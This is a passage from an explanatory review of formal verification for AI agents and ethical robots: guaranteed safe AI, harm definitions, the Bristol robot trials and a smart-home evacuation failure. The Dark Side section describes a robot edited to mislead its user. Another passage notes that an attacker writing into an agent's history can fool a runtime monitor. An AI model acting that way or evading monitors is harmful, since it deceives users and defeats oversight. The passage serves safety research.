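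*Tether* (2026) goes furthest in proving facts about the rules themselves. Its benchmark policy has 24 rules with many exceptions, so it is hard to tell by reading them whether they work together. A user can instead ask a short question, such as whether secret data can ever reach the agent. A language model then tries either to prove that it cannot, for action sequences of any length, or to find a counterexample. The protection still depends on the right data being marked as secret.

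*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the value of checking an agent's history depends as much on what the history contains as on how expressive the rule language is. An attacker who can write into that history may be able to make a forbidden action look permissible to a monitor. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) separates the types of evidence, classing VeriGuard as theorem proving and AgentSpec as runtime monitoring. It has another category for methods in which one language model judges another's plan without a formal proof.

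Almost all the rules tested with AgentSpec and VeriGuard concern security, access, physical danger or the law. AgentSpec's check for "code with bias issues", which flagged 27 of 30 programs, is the closest to an ethical rule. The rules about fire and poisoning protect people, as the aircraft's first principle does, but none of them ranks one harm against another or balances a person's safety against their wishes.

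The rule languages are only part of the problem. AgentSpec could express the care robot's ban on calling for help, with the call as the trigger, a responsive user's refusal as the condition, and stopping as the response. A duty to call within four minutes is harder to express, because AgentSpec reacts to events and the robot breaks this duty by doing nothing. The greater difficulty is checking a condition like the user's refusal. Software can look up whether a nurse has access to a database more easily than it can tell whether a frightened person on the floor has refused help.

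### A guarantee about the world

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about outcomes. Their framework, guaranteed safe AI, has three components besides the AI system. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, ideally through collective deliberation. The verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or puts a numerical bound on how well it does. ARIA's Safeguarded AI would place such a verifier as a gatekeeper between a powerful AI system and the world. The AI's inner workings can be opaque, provided that it supplies a proof with each proposed action. A program of a few hundred lines can check a proof, even though finding one may be very hard.

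Formally, a guaranteed safe system is a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩:

- π, the policy, gives a probability for each action, based on everything the system has observed and done so far.
- m, the world model, takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next.
- ψ, the specification, assigns each policy and world model a number between 0 and 1.
- V, the verifier, calculates or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range.

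The world model returns a set of probabilities because designers often cannot justify a single one. Suppose an aircraft considers one field and lands there if its camera reports no people, and otherwise uses a site known to be empty. The designers know only that at most 2% of such fields have people in them and that the camera misses people between 1% and 5% of the time. The highest probability of landing on someone that these figures allow, ψ, is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. If the limit is one in ten thousand, the verifier rejects the design.

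The designers add a second camera with the same error rates, and the aircraft now lands only if both report an empty field. If the cameras fail independently, the highest probability is 0.02 × 0.05² = 0.00005, or one in twenty thousand, and the design passes. But long grass may hide people from both cameras at once, and the true risk could then still be one in a thousand. The proof would be logically valid but would rest on the false assumption that the cameras fail independently.

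Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| World model | None | No model needed, because the guarantee holds in every possible world |
| Specification | None | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | No numerical guarantee | A proven bound, with a proof short enough for people to read |

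The ethical aircraft's proof assumes nothing about how the world behaves, which puts it at the top level of the scale for world models, but it covers only the agent's choices. To prove anything about whether people get hurt, the designers would need to model the world's behaviour and defend that model.

Some of the paper's examples are more developed than others. For a self-driving car, the specification is a ranked "rulebook", much like an ethical policy. The car also monitors whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and switches to a simpler system if they fail. The household robot's specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", but its world model lists only the layouts of homes, the tasks and the robot's constraints, not the people who live there.

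### Harm as a specification

A specification against harm needs a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues propose one that uses a causal model, a set of equations in which a user can change one event and calculate what would have followed. Every outcome has a utility from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the model also contains a default utility, which represents what is normal in the situation. An event causes harm if two conditions hold:

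1. The outcome is worse than the default.
2. A different event would have led to a better outcome.

This definition of harm handles forced choices sensibly. Suppose the default utility is 1 and the only options are landing on the road, with a utility of 0.6, and landing on people, with a utility of 0. Landing on the road causes no harm, because the alternative was worse. Landing on people would cause harm, because the road was available.

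The ethical verdict depends heavily on the default. Suppose an unconscious user will end up at 0.2 if the care robot does nothing and at 0.7 if it calls for help. If the default is a normal day, say 0.8, then failing to call causes harm. If the default is what happens to someone who falls at home without a robot, it is 0.2, and failing to call causes no harm. The event and its consequences are the same in both cases, and the verdict changes only because the designers have taken a different view of what the robot owes its user.

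Dalrymple's example of a guarantee for Safeguarded AI, from the same year, counts only harm to people who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing, so an AI that does nothing always passes. That may suit the controller of an electricity grid with a safe fallback, but a care robot that ignored every fall would also pass.

Someone also has to choose the utilities, which might cover only physical injury or also the distress of a user whose refusal the robot overrides. Designers often use a measurable proxy, but one that usually tracks harm can stop tracking it when a capable system optimises for it. Learning the specification from data is also difficult because many different sets of preferences can fit the same human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point and describe applying it in a complex world model as "to put it mildly, a challenge".

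### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Andrew Dickson, one of the critics Ammann answers, argued in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, and that no one can represent the physical world in symbols accurately enough. In his view, the most serious threats from AI involve human bodies and minds, which are too complex to model, and nobody could measure their initial state in enough detail. He therefore expected rough estimates of real-world safety at best. Even with a valid proof about a machine, a buyer could not be sure that their machine matched the one in the proof.

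Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. If it predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, it can be right even if nobody knows the exact temperature. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation because it allows for everything that could happen, and perhaps for some things that could not. In the landing example, an overapproximation would not assume that the cameras fail independently. It would give the correct bound of one in a thousand, and the verifier would reject the second design too. Overapproximating makes the guarantee more reliable, but it also makes useful systems harder to approve.

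The specification can allow a small probability of harm, as Martinez Suñe points out in reply to Dickson, who had described the framework's supporters as promising failure rates of zero. This corrects Dickson's description, but the probability still depends on the world model.

The two sides disagree most sharply about machines that make DNA to order. Dickson argued that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann replied that ruling out infection requires much less, because a tool could check whether any protein in the virus would help it enter a human cell, and reject the sequence if so. This check would also block some useful gene therapies. Omohundro would avoid the biology by having the machine make only sequences that a safety board has approved. It is much easier to prove that a machine follows this rule, because the board decides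 what is safe.

The guarantee also weakens the longer the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a world model has at most probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand, this lower bound is 90% after a thousand steps but only 37% after ten thousand. They suggest approving a system for short periods and monitoring it for signs that the model has failed. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes monitoring but objects that it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. That is a fair objection to the word "guarantee", but monitoring is still useful when a proof rests on assumptions.

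Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit, so regulators can challenge them. Hatfield-Dodds replies that someone must still show that the model matches reality, and would rather put the effort into studying the threats directly.

Ammann considers the approach best suited to fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She thinks it is less suitable where the result depends on what individual people do, and she does not expect it to produce safe chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for something as open as natural language. Both limits apply to much of what a care robot does, such as judging from a few words whether a particular user is refusing help or is merely embarrassed.

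The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* similarly states that the methods of the time could not give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. It describes formal verification as giving a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions". It lists approaches that further work might make practical, including proofs that AI-written code, the software around a model and the measures that contain the model meet precise specifications. It also asks how to ensure that a system which meets its specification benefits society, and leaves that question to further research.

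### When proofs become cheap

Dickson also doubted that AI would help in time, mainly because he expected it to improve proving more than modelling. AI has since improved at proving faster than most people expected. In early 2025 Ammann reported that the success rate of language models trained to write proofs had risen from 26% to 63% in a year on a standard set of problems. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how long some logic problems take to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the result came with a proof checked by Lean, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument.

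Lean applies the same checks to a proof from an untrusted AI as to one from a professor, so it matters less who writes the proof. Having an AI write proofs also removes some of the practical limits on earlier work. Bremner and colleagues needed days to check each property of their Asimov robot with three tasks, and could not check it with the five tasks used in trials. Once someone has described the robot's program in Lean, an AI system might prove the result for any number of tasks at once, as *Tether* does for sequences of any length. Engineers could also repeat a proof whenever the rules changed, which would make it easier to correct a bad rule after a system is in use.

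Lean cannot check whether a theorem is the one people needed. An AI could prove that an aircraft follows the reversed ranking printed in 2013 as easily as the intended one. The risk of proving the wrong theorem increases when a language model translates the rules into logic and then proves that the program obeys its translation. Someone has to read each theorem to check that it states the intended rule, and there will be many more to read as proofs become easier to produce.

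Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using AI to criticise a proposed specification or find cases in which two versions differ. The care robot's original and repaired rules about falls differ when the user is unconscious, and a carer shown that case could choose between them without reading any logic. The rules also differ when a conscious user refuses help, but the carer and the user may disagree about how long the robot should respect the refusal.

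## Trials of rule-following robots

Researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory ran ethical rules on physical robots in small arenas, where other robots stood in for people. They tested whether a robot that makes the right choice can also reach someone in time, which a proof about its choices does not show.

### One person and a hole

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) used small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One e-puck, the rescuer, had the consequence engine, the governor that simulates each action before the robot takes it. The rescuer's goal was on the other side of an arena measuring 2.2 by 1.8 metres. Another e-puck, the stand-in for a human, drove straight towards a square hole 60 centimetres wide. The hole existed only in software, and the stand-in could not detect it. The researchers gave the rescuer the hole's position, and an external motion-tracking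 system gave it the stand-in's position.

Winfield and colleagues explain the ethical rule with an example in which 0 means safe, 4 a low-speed collision and 10 a fall into the hole:

| Rescuer's action | Danger to rescuer | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right, into the human's path | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If every action leaves the human equally safe, the robot does whatever is safest for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the human, so here it turns right and risks a collision.

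The real rescue robot compared about 30 possible destinations. A laptop ran the simulation 600 times faster than real time, so every half second it could simulate 300 seconds of movement, or ten seconds for each destination. It then repeated the process with updated positions.

The rescuer avoided the hole in every run when it was alone. With one stand-in, the rescuer moved into the stand-in's path every time, and the stand-in's own collision avoidance made it turn aside. Winfield and colleagues do not report the number of runs. The simulation wrongly assumed that the stand-in would travel in a perfectly straight line, but updates every half second corrected the error as the robots approached each other.

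### Two people and one rescuer

The researchers then added a second stand-in, at the same distance from the hole as the first. Winfield's blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014) gives the results of 33 runs:

| Stand-ins rescued | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

With so few runs, the true rate of complete failure could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 59%.

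Winfield writes that there was clearly time to save one stand-in, but the rescuer sometimes "dithers". It started towards one, detected that the other was also in danger, and kept changing direction until it was too late to save either. The engine scored the two rescues about equally and had no rule for staying with its first choice. The successes depended on chance, because small differences in the robots' starting positions and times sometimes meant the engine detected one danger first.

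The researchers could have added a rule to break the tie but decided not to, partly because they thought ethicists should choose such a rule and partly because they wanted to test an evenly balanced dilemma. An ethicist's advice would matter if the robot had to choose between, say, a child and an adult. But with two identical stand-ins at equal distances, picking one at random and sticking with it would probably have saved at least one in most of the 14 failures.

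The proofs about a rewritten version of this engine did not reveal the problem. In the grid model that Dennis and colleagues built for the proofs, the robot always saved at least one person, and saved both 28% of the time. The physical robot saved at least one person in 58% of runs and both in 9%. One likely reason is that the modelled robot completed each move in a single step, so it could not lose time by turning back halfway.

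### Humanoid robots and Asimov's laws

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved on to NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. A red NAO played the human and a blue one had to follow Asimov's laws. The arena had two tables, one of them at a location the researchers designated as dangerous. The red robot could walk to a table or tell the blue robot aloud to go to one.

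The blue robot had an "ethical layer", a governor that ran about once a second. It inferred where the red robot was going from the direction it was facing. It then simulated walking to either table or to one of three points on the red robot's path, and scored the results for safety and obedience. The four tests had these outcomes:

| Situation | Blue robot's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its goal is the dangerous table, and nobody has given it an order | Goes to the safe table |
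| The red robot orders it to the dangerous table | Obeys |
| The red robot walks towards danger | Blocks the red robot, then continues to its own goal |
| The red robot gives an order, then walks towards danger | Blocks the red robot, then obeys |

Vanderelst and Winfield show the paths from five runs of each test. They also stopped the robot from switching actions because of small measurement errors, one cause of indecision. The layer overrode the robot's current action only if the best option scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best. They did not test this rule with two people in danger, where two equally good rescues might score too close together for the layer to choose one.

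Bremner and colleagues repeated the four tests using the decision module they had formally verified, and added a fifth. The robot followed the laws in all five. They describe one run of each test, which they call representative of several, but do not say how many runs they did.

The trials exposed timing errors that the proof could not cover. The blue robot misjudged how long it would take to walk to the interception point, and reached the red robot from the side instead of waiting in its path. It still succeeded because it kept updating its plan. In the fifth test, the researchers added a rule that favoured arriving early while the human was still far from danger. The blue robot then got into the red robot's path, but stopped the red robot much closer to the dangerous table.

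To fit this rule into the arena, the researchers also cut the distance that counted as dangerous from one metre to half a metre. For a real hazard, someone would have to find out how close a person can safely get.

The ethical layer also recorded its beliefs, the options it considered, their scores and the reasons for each choice. The researchers call this record an "ethical black box", after aircraft flight recorders, because investigators could consult it after an accident.

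### A helpful robot turned against its user

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) showed how easily someone could misuse a robot like this. The two NAOs played a game with two buttons, one that earned a reward and one that earned a penalty. The blue robot knew which was which, but the red robot, again playing the human, did not. The blue robot could do nothing, walk to either button or point to either one. It assumed the human would follow its advice.

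For each action, the blue robot predicted where both robots would end up. It then calculated a value for each of them,

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))),

where *d* is that robot's final distance in metres from the wrong button. The value is about 0.08 at the wrong button and over 0.99 a metre away. If *h* is the human's value and *r* is the blue robot's, a single line of code determined which one the robot tried to maximise:

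| Version | Maximises | Human heads for the right button | Human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *h* | Does nothing, and the human wins | Points to the right button, and the human switches and wins |
| Competitive | *r* | Goes there itself and blocks the human | Goes to the right button and lets the human lose |
| Aggressive | −*h* | Points to the wrong button, and the human switches and loses | Does nothing, and the human loses |

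Vanderelst and Winfield show three runs of each of the six cases. They call the result "hardly surprising", because helping and harming someone both require predicting what that person will do.

This robot used a numerical score, not the verified module that Bremner and colleagues built later. But a proof would not have prevented the change, because it applies only to the version of the program that the researchers checked. If someone edits the program afterwards, the robot may still come with a proof that no longer describes what it does.

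Repeating the verification would expose the aggressive version if the specification still required the robot to help the human. But anyone who can rewrite the rules may also be able to rewrite the specification, and could then prove that the robot always gives bad advice. The public therefore needs to know who can change the rules and the specification, who approves the changes, and whether anyone checks that the robot is running the approved version.

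Vanderelst and Winfield discuss three groups who might misuse this control. A manufacturer could exploit its customers, much as Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions. Users or support engineers could choose harmful settings, by mistake or on purpose. Hackers could alter a whole fleet of driverless cars. Fixed rules would prevent the misuse of settings, and encryption or a check with a secure server would make hacking harder, but a determined attacker might steal the keys. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that these risks raise serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all.

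The experiment does not fully support the researchers' conclusion that explicit rules make a robot especially vulnerable because an attacker only has to change a few of them. They did not try to corrupt a robot without explicit rules, and any assistant that can predict people's movements could be turned against those people. Keeping the rules in one place also makes it easier for an inspector to compare them with the approved version.

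People also have good reasons to change a robot's rules, such as when patients' needs change. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* describes a system that can add or remove a care robot's SLEEC rules while it is running. Each change would need a new check, and an attacker could use the same feature to alter the rules.

### What the trials leave untested

The Bristol trials used real motors, moving robots and imperfect predictions, but external cameras provided nearly all the information about where the robots were. Onboard sensing included the e-pucks' proximity sensors and the blue NAO's speech recognition.

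A few successful runs are also weak evidence of how often a robot would fail. If a robot succeeds in all of *n* independent runs, then at 95% confidence its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). After five successes, that is 45%. Showing with the same confidence that the robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts would take about 3,000 successful runs. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robots' behaviour, notes that runs on real robots take physical time, which makes large samples difficult.

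Even 3,000 runs would cover only the kinds of situation the researchers had tried, which might not include a wet floor, a third person in danger or a child who runs around the robot. The model checker covered combinations of labels that nobody would think to stage, but trials can show how often the labels are wrong in the situations tested.

*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) warns against treating measurements such as force or temperature as direct evidence about human injury. It also recommends that if someone outside the system has to step in, researchers report a rescue and not credit the robot with preventing the accident. The Bristol experiments measured how close robots came to a virtual hole or a marked table, but did not test whether a frightened person would stop for a robot 60 centimetres tall.

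### No direct comparison yet

No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a formally verified ethical controller with an unverified one on the same physical robot. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* comes closest in subject. It reports a proof-of-concept test on a real robot in which enforcing the rules caused negligible delay. One rule tells a robot supervising exercise to encourage a patient who does too few repetitions, but to suspend the session and alert a nurse if the exercises have caused physical problems.

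*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) compares a robot's behaviour before and after checking. The researchers scored recorded runs against rules written in temporal logic, then used the scores to retrain the software. On a small wheeled robot, compliance with a rule about smooth navigation improved by 27%. But the rules concerned driving, not ethics, and the researchers checked only a sample of runs, which proves nothing about the rest.

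In *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026) trained a language model to act as a governor for a robot arm by judging written descriptions of actions. The model classified 73% of the test descriptions correctly but missed about a third of the unacceptable ones. They tested the governor only on simulated tasks, not on a physical arm.

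The two sets of NAO experiments come closest to comparing verified and unverified controllers, because Bremner and colleagues repeated the earlier tests with a verified module. Both versions followed the laws, but the robots walked at different speeds and the 2019 paper gives no success rates. A fair trial would change only the controller, keeping the same robot, sensors and situations. Even then, the controllers might behave identically in ordinary runs, since a programming error may matter only in rare circumstances. Researchers could look for those circumstances by running a model checker on the unverified controller, then stage any counterexamples with the physical robot.

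## Why a correct proof can rest on the wrong ethics

If people already trust the rules in a program's specification, a proof that the program meets the specification lets them trust it to follow those rules. The proof gives them no new reason to trust the rules, because it takes the rules as given.

Suppose a care home manager is 70% sure that a robot's rules are right and, independently, 80% sure that its program follows them. The manager should then be 56% sure that the robot follows the right rules. A flawless proof that the program follows its rules raises the 80% to 100%, and therefore the 56% to 70%. Further proofs of this kind cannot raise the figure above 70%, because all the remaining doubt is about the rules.

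*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) quotes the logician J. Barkley Rosser's challenge to anyone who replaces a vague intuition with a precise definition: "How do you intend to show that they are the same?" Rosser was asking about logical correctness, but the question is at least as hard for ethics, where people's intuitions also differ from one another.

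### The house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher found an example in their own work on Juno, a system presented in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* by Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues. Juno puts an existing ethical reasoner called HERA inside an agent that AJPF can check. HERA can judge an action by any of several ethical theories. In the example, a Juno agent runs a smart home in which a fire breaks out at night. The agent can turn on the lights and attempt an evacuation. Its designers expected it to do both, but it would not attempt an evacuation when it reasoned by the principle of double effect.

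The principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology, allows an action with both good and bad effects only if the harm is a side effect, not the aim or the means. People often use it to explain why a doctor may give a dying patient enough morphine to relieve pain, even if the drug might shorten the patient's life, but may not kill the patient to end the pain.

To apply the principle, the software needs a causal model, which lists the possible actions, the background facts, the consequences and the mechanisms that connect them. Dennis and Fisher print a version with four mechanisms:

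- The lights are on if the house turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight.
- People leave if the house attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave or if the house contains no danger.

Dennis's slides add a fifth, that fire causes danger. The model also gives some consequences a utility, which can be negative. The lights being on has a utility of −1, because they use electricity, and people being safe has a utility of 10. Finally, the model records what each action is meant to achieve. The house attempts an evacuation so that people will leave, and turns on the lights so that they will be on.

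In this model, one event causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. The lights are therefore a cause of people's safety at night, because nobody can find the way out in the dark.

An action is permissible only if it meets five conditions. The table shows how they apply to turning on the lights and evacuating at night. Utilities that Dennis and Fisher do not list are set to zero, and doing both is assumed to combine the intended consequences of each.

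| Condition | Printed numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The action is not bad in itself | No utility listed for either action, so 0 | Met |
| 2. No intended consequence is bad | Lights on: −1 | Broken |
| 3. At least one intended consequence is good | People leave: 0; lights on: −1 | Broken |
| 4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one | Lights on (−1) is a means to safety (10) | Broken |
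| 5. The consequences add up to more than zero | −1 + 10 = 9 | Met |

Dennis and Fisher attribute the problem to condition 4, which they had not fully understood when they wrote the model. But the printed numbers also violate conditions 2 and 3. The house intends the lights to be on, which counts as bad, and people to leave, which has no value of its own. It does not intend safety, which is the only good consequence.

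The other options do no better:

| Option during a fire | Total utility | Conditions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Night: lights and evacuation | 9 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Night: evacuation only | 0 | 3, 5 |
| Night: lights only | −1 | 2, 3, 5 |
| Night: neither | 0 | 3, 5 |
| Daylight: evacuation only | 10 | 3 |

A Juno agent does nothing when it finds no permissible action, so on these numbers the house would also leave people in a fire at noon, when the lights make no difference. A utilitarian agent, which chooses the action with the highest total, would turn on the lights and evacuate.

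Dennis and Fisher call the printed model simplified, so the full program may not have had all these faults. The conditions also vary between publications. As worded, condition 2 allows an intended consequence to be neutral, but the 2024 formula requires its utility to be above zero. An earlier poster by the same group, *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* (Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, 2018), requires only that the utility not be negative, so the 2024 formula is probably a misprint. The 2024 formula for condition 4 is also stricter than the condition's wording, because it forbids a bad consequence from leading even to a neutral one.

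Dennis's slides give leaving the house a utility of −1 too, so every evacuation has a bad intended consequence and uses it as a means to safety. Evacuating therefore breaks conditions 2 and 4, even in daylight. The 2021 version of the case avoids this by raising the utility of leaving to zero during a fire.

Dennis and Fisher are inclined to repair the model by treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The lights would then be neutral, and the electricity would be a side effect that helps nobody escape. This satisfies conditions 2 and 4, but condition 3 still fails until someone adds safety to the house's intentions. With both changes the total is still 9, and the house evacuates.

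### Would the residents have noticed?

Dennis and Fisher use the house example to argue that a system's ethics still need verifying even if stakeholders have read and approved its explicit ethical rules. Supporters of such rules often argue that this approval would make the system correct by construction, so nobody would need to verify its ethics.

Each line of the model looks reasonable. Lights do use electricity, people do need to see, and a rule against using harm as a means sounds admirable. The fault appears only when someone follows the chain from the lights to people's safety, notices the −1 at its start, and applies condition 4. The size of the −1 relative to the 10 is irrelevant because condition 4 depends only on whether a consequence is bad, so a utility of −0.001 would also have trapped the residents.

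Dennis and Fisher did not show the model to any residents, so their view that many people would have missed the fault is a judgement about one example. It is plausible because the specialists who wrote the model missed the fault. They then could not agree on how to fix it.

The repair would be just as hard to evaluate, because both versions of the model describe the same house, lights and electricity bill, and a resident would have no obvious reason to prefer one. Yet the choice between them helps determine whether the house evacuates. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, notes a related weakness of HERA, which is that a person has to build its causal models in advance and the agent cannot revise them when it learns something new.

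Residents would find the house's behaviour much easier to judge. A resident who read "if there is a fire at night, the house stays dark and does not evacuate" would refuse to sign.

### Two kinds of property

Dennis and Fisher distinguish two kinds of property worth proving about an ethical machine. The first is that the programmers implemented the ethical reasoning correctly, for example that the machine always chooses the option its theory ranks as least unethical. The second is that the rules give the expected answer in chosen scenarios.

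The burning house could pass every check of the first kind because its program applies the five conditions correctly, even though those conditions forbid the evacuation. A check of the second kind would catch the fault. Dennis and Fisher tried to verify that the house always evacuates in a fire, by day or night and whatever else is happening. The printed model fails this check, and a counterexample would show people still inside the dark house.

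Scenario checks partly answer the objection that a proof adds no confidence in the rules. A scenario check compares a general theory with a simple judgement about a particular case, reached separately. If they agree, the judgement lends some support to the theory, and if not, at least one of them is wrong. The extra confidence comes from the judgement, though, and the proof only shows that the theory agrees with it.

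The judgement can also be mistaken. If the fire is in the only stairwell, people may be safer behind a closed bedroom door, and a house that always evacuates would send them into the smoke. The printed model cannot represent this, because in it people who leave are always safe. Somebody also has to think of each scenario, just as stakeholders have to think of each concern they list for SLEEC rules.

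Even a sensible expectation can go wrong when someone translates it into logic. Dennis and colleagues proved this property for a utilitarian and a Kantian agent, but report no such proof for double effect:

G (B fire → ◊D evacuate),

where D means that the agent has attempted the action. It guarantees that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it will eventually attempt an evacuation. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so an agent that waited an hour would comply. In the 2024 model, an agent would also comply if it attempted the evacuation in the dark and nobody could get out. A better property would require people to be able to see when the evacuation starts, and would set a time limit.

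Dennis's slides also list "sanity checks", such as legal limits and overriding safety concerns. People are more likely to agree on these than on a complete ethical theory, so they are good candidates for the second class.

### When people disagree about the answer

In the best-known moral dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Dennis and Fisher point out that small changes in how such a case is worded can greatly change people's opinions, and that many versions have no generally accepted answer. For those versions, a verifier has no correct output to check against.

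Most decisions are not dilemmas. Charisi and colleagues define a dilemma as a choice in which every option violates some "considered judgement", a common-sense agreement such as that murder is bad except in exceptional circumstances. They contrast this with the Cake or Death problem, in which a machine is uncertain whether it is ethical to kill people or to bake them a cake. The answer is obvious to a person, but a machine has no common sense unless somebody supplies it. They want philosophers to work out the minimum set of considered judgements that machines need. A proof that a machine respects those judgements would be useful even if nobody ever resolved dilemmas such as the trolley problem.

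For a real dilemma, a proof can still establish which choice a machine will make, so people can challenge that choice before an accident instead of after one. Nallur reports that machine ethics researchers tend to use dilemmas to test whether an implementation method works. Such a test can confirm that a utilitarian program gives the utilitarian answer, but not that utilitarianism is right.

People also disagree about everyday matters. Bentzen and colleagues describe a house shortly before Christmas in which a mother has not yet wrapped the presents. The house can turn on a video game to keep her child quiet, although the model counts playing it as bad for the child. Each ethical theory recommends something different:

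| Theory | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Turn on the game | The mother can watch her favourite show, which has a higher utility than wrapping |
| Kantian | Turn on the game and remind her about the presents | The wrapping benefits the child, who is then not merely a means to someone else's end |
| Double effect | Do nothing | Both other options use a bad effect to obtain a good one |

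A model checker could verify three agents, each following a different ethical theory, and all three could pass. Choosing one theory does not end the disagreement, because a theory can have several formal versions. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) presents increasingly strong versions of that doctrine and offers a way to verify that an existing AI system complies with one, but someone must first decide how strong the version should be.

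One response is to let a machine consult several ethical theories. Scallan reports that Marcus Pivato of the Centre d'Économie de la Sorbonne presented this idea at the Manchester tutorial in November 2026. The machine treats each theory as a voter and combines the votes by a method such as approval voting, in which a voter can support any number of options. If each theory supported only its own recommendation in the Christmas case, the result would be a three-way tie. Designers would also have to decide which theories to include, and although a proof could show that the machine counts the votes correctly, it could not show that the designers chose the right theories.

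In an ethics statement, Dennis and colleagues ask whose ethics a system captures, who is excluded from the consultation, and when society's values should override those of an individual user. They think the main danger of such work is that people will see it as a complete solution. When people disagree about values, verification can check whether a machine follows what a legitimate process decides, but it cannot replace that process.

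### Cases nobody thought of

A finite list of rules can, in one sense, cover every situation, though another objection holds that it can't. The care robot's rule against charging during an alarm covers infinitely many sequences of events, and the aircraft's ranking applies to any plan whose violations someone has labelled. But a general rule may produce a terrible answer in a case its authors never imagined.

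Juno handles some exceptions through contexts. A context is a condition, such as "it is night", and the changes to the ethical model that apply while the condition is true. In a small example, turning off the lights has a utility of 1 because it saves electricity, while poor visibility has a utility of −10 during the day and evening but 0 at night, when people are asleep. In the evening, turning off a light scores 1 − 10 = −9, so the house leaves it on. At night the score is 1, so the house turns it off.

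If a fire started at night, a house with only these three contexts would still turn off the lights. The designers can add a context for fire, but only if they anticipate one. They must also ensure that contexts that can apply at the same time never assign different values to the same thing, because Juno has no way to resolve the conflict.

AJPF can check every combination and sequence of the listed contexts, and it can produce a counterexample if a user's change to the rules breaks an important property. But a new kind of emergency will not be on the list. In that situation, the house could do something dreadful even though the program obeyed its rules and the proof was correct.

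The practical response is to restrict where such machines work. Charisi and colleagues consider explicit rules best suited to limited domains where designers can predict the context. Dennis and Fisher also imagine systems that learn their users' values after deployment, encode them as rules and recheck those rules against standard scenarios. This would let the rules change as people discovered gaps, though the scenarios could also have gaps.

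### A proof is not a machine

Computer scientists argued about the limits of proof long before anyone tried to verify an ethical robot. In *Program Verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that a program running on a computer is part of the physical world. Since no deduction can guarantee what a physical object will do, he concluded that complete reliability through program verification was "not even a theoretical possibility".

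In an angry reply titled *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) accused Fetzer of attacking a position nobody held, since specialists had carefully described the limits of their proofs. They called his article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and criticised the journal for publishing it. The editor answered that the article had gone through four reviewers and four rounds of revision.

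In a reply printed with the letter, Fetzer distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract structures, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is not conclusive. Fetzer objected only to pursuing verification in the false belief that it could guarantee a program's performance, so the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested.

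Fetzer's objection applies to the ethical aircraft's program as much as to any other. A memory fault could corrupt its ranking of harms, and no theorem about the program would prevent that. Proving the program correct is still worthwhile, because it rules out one cause of failure and lets engineers concentrate on the hardware and sensors.

In *Fetzer*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) refutes the claim that nobody can verify a program. If a specification is trivially true, anyone can prove in one step that a real program meets it. For example, every robot satisfies the specification "the robot harms someone or it does not". The argument also shows that a valid proof is worth little when its specification is empty.

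### How people come to believe a proof

De Millo and colleagues had already criticised verification on other grounds in 1979. They argued that mathematicians do not believe a theorem just because someone has written a proof. Mathematicians explain the proof to colleagues, send it to referees, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work. This exposes errors, though sometimes slowly. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw.

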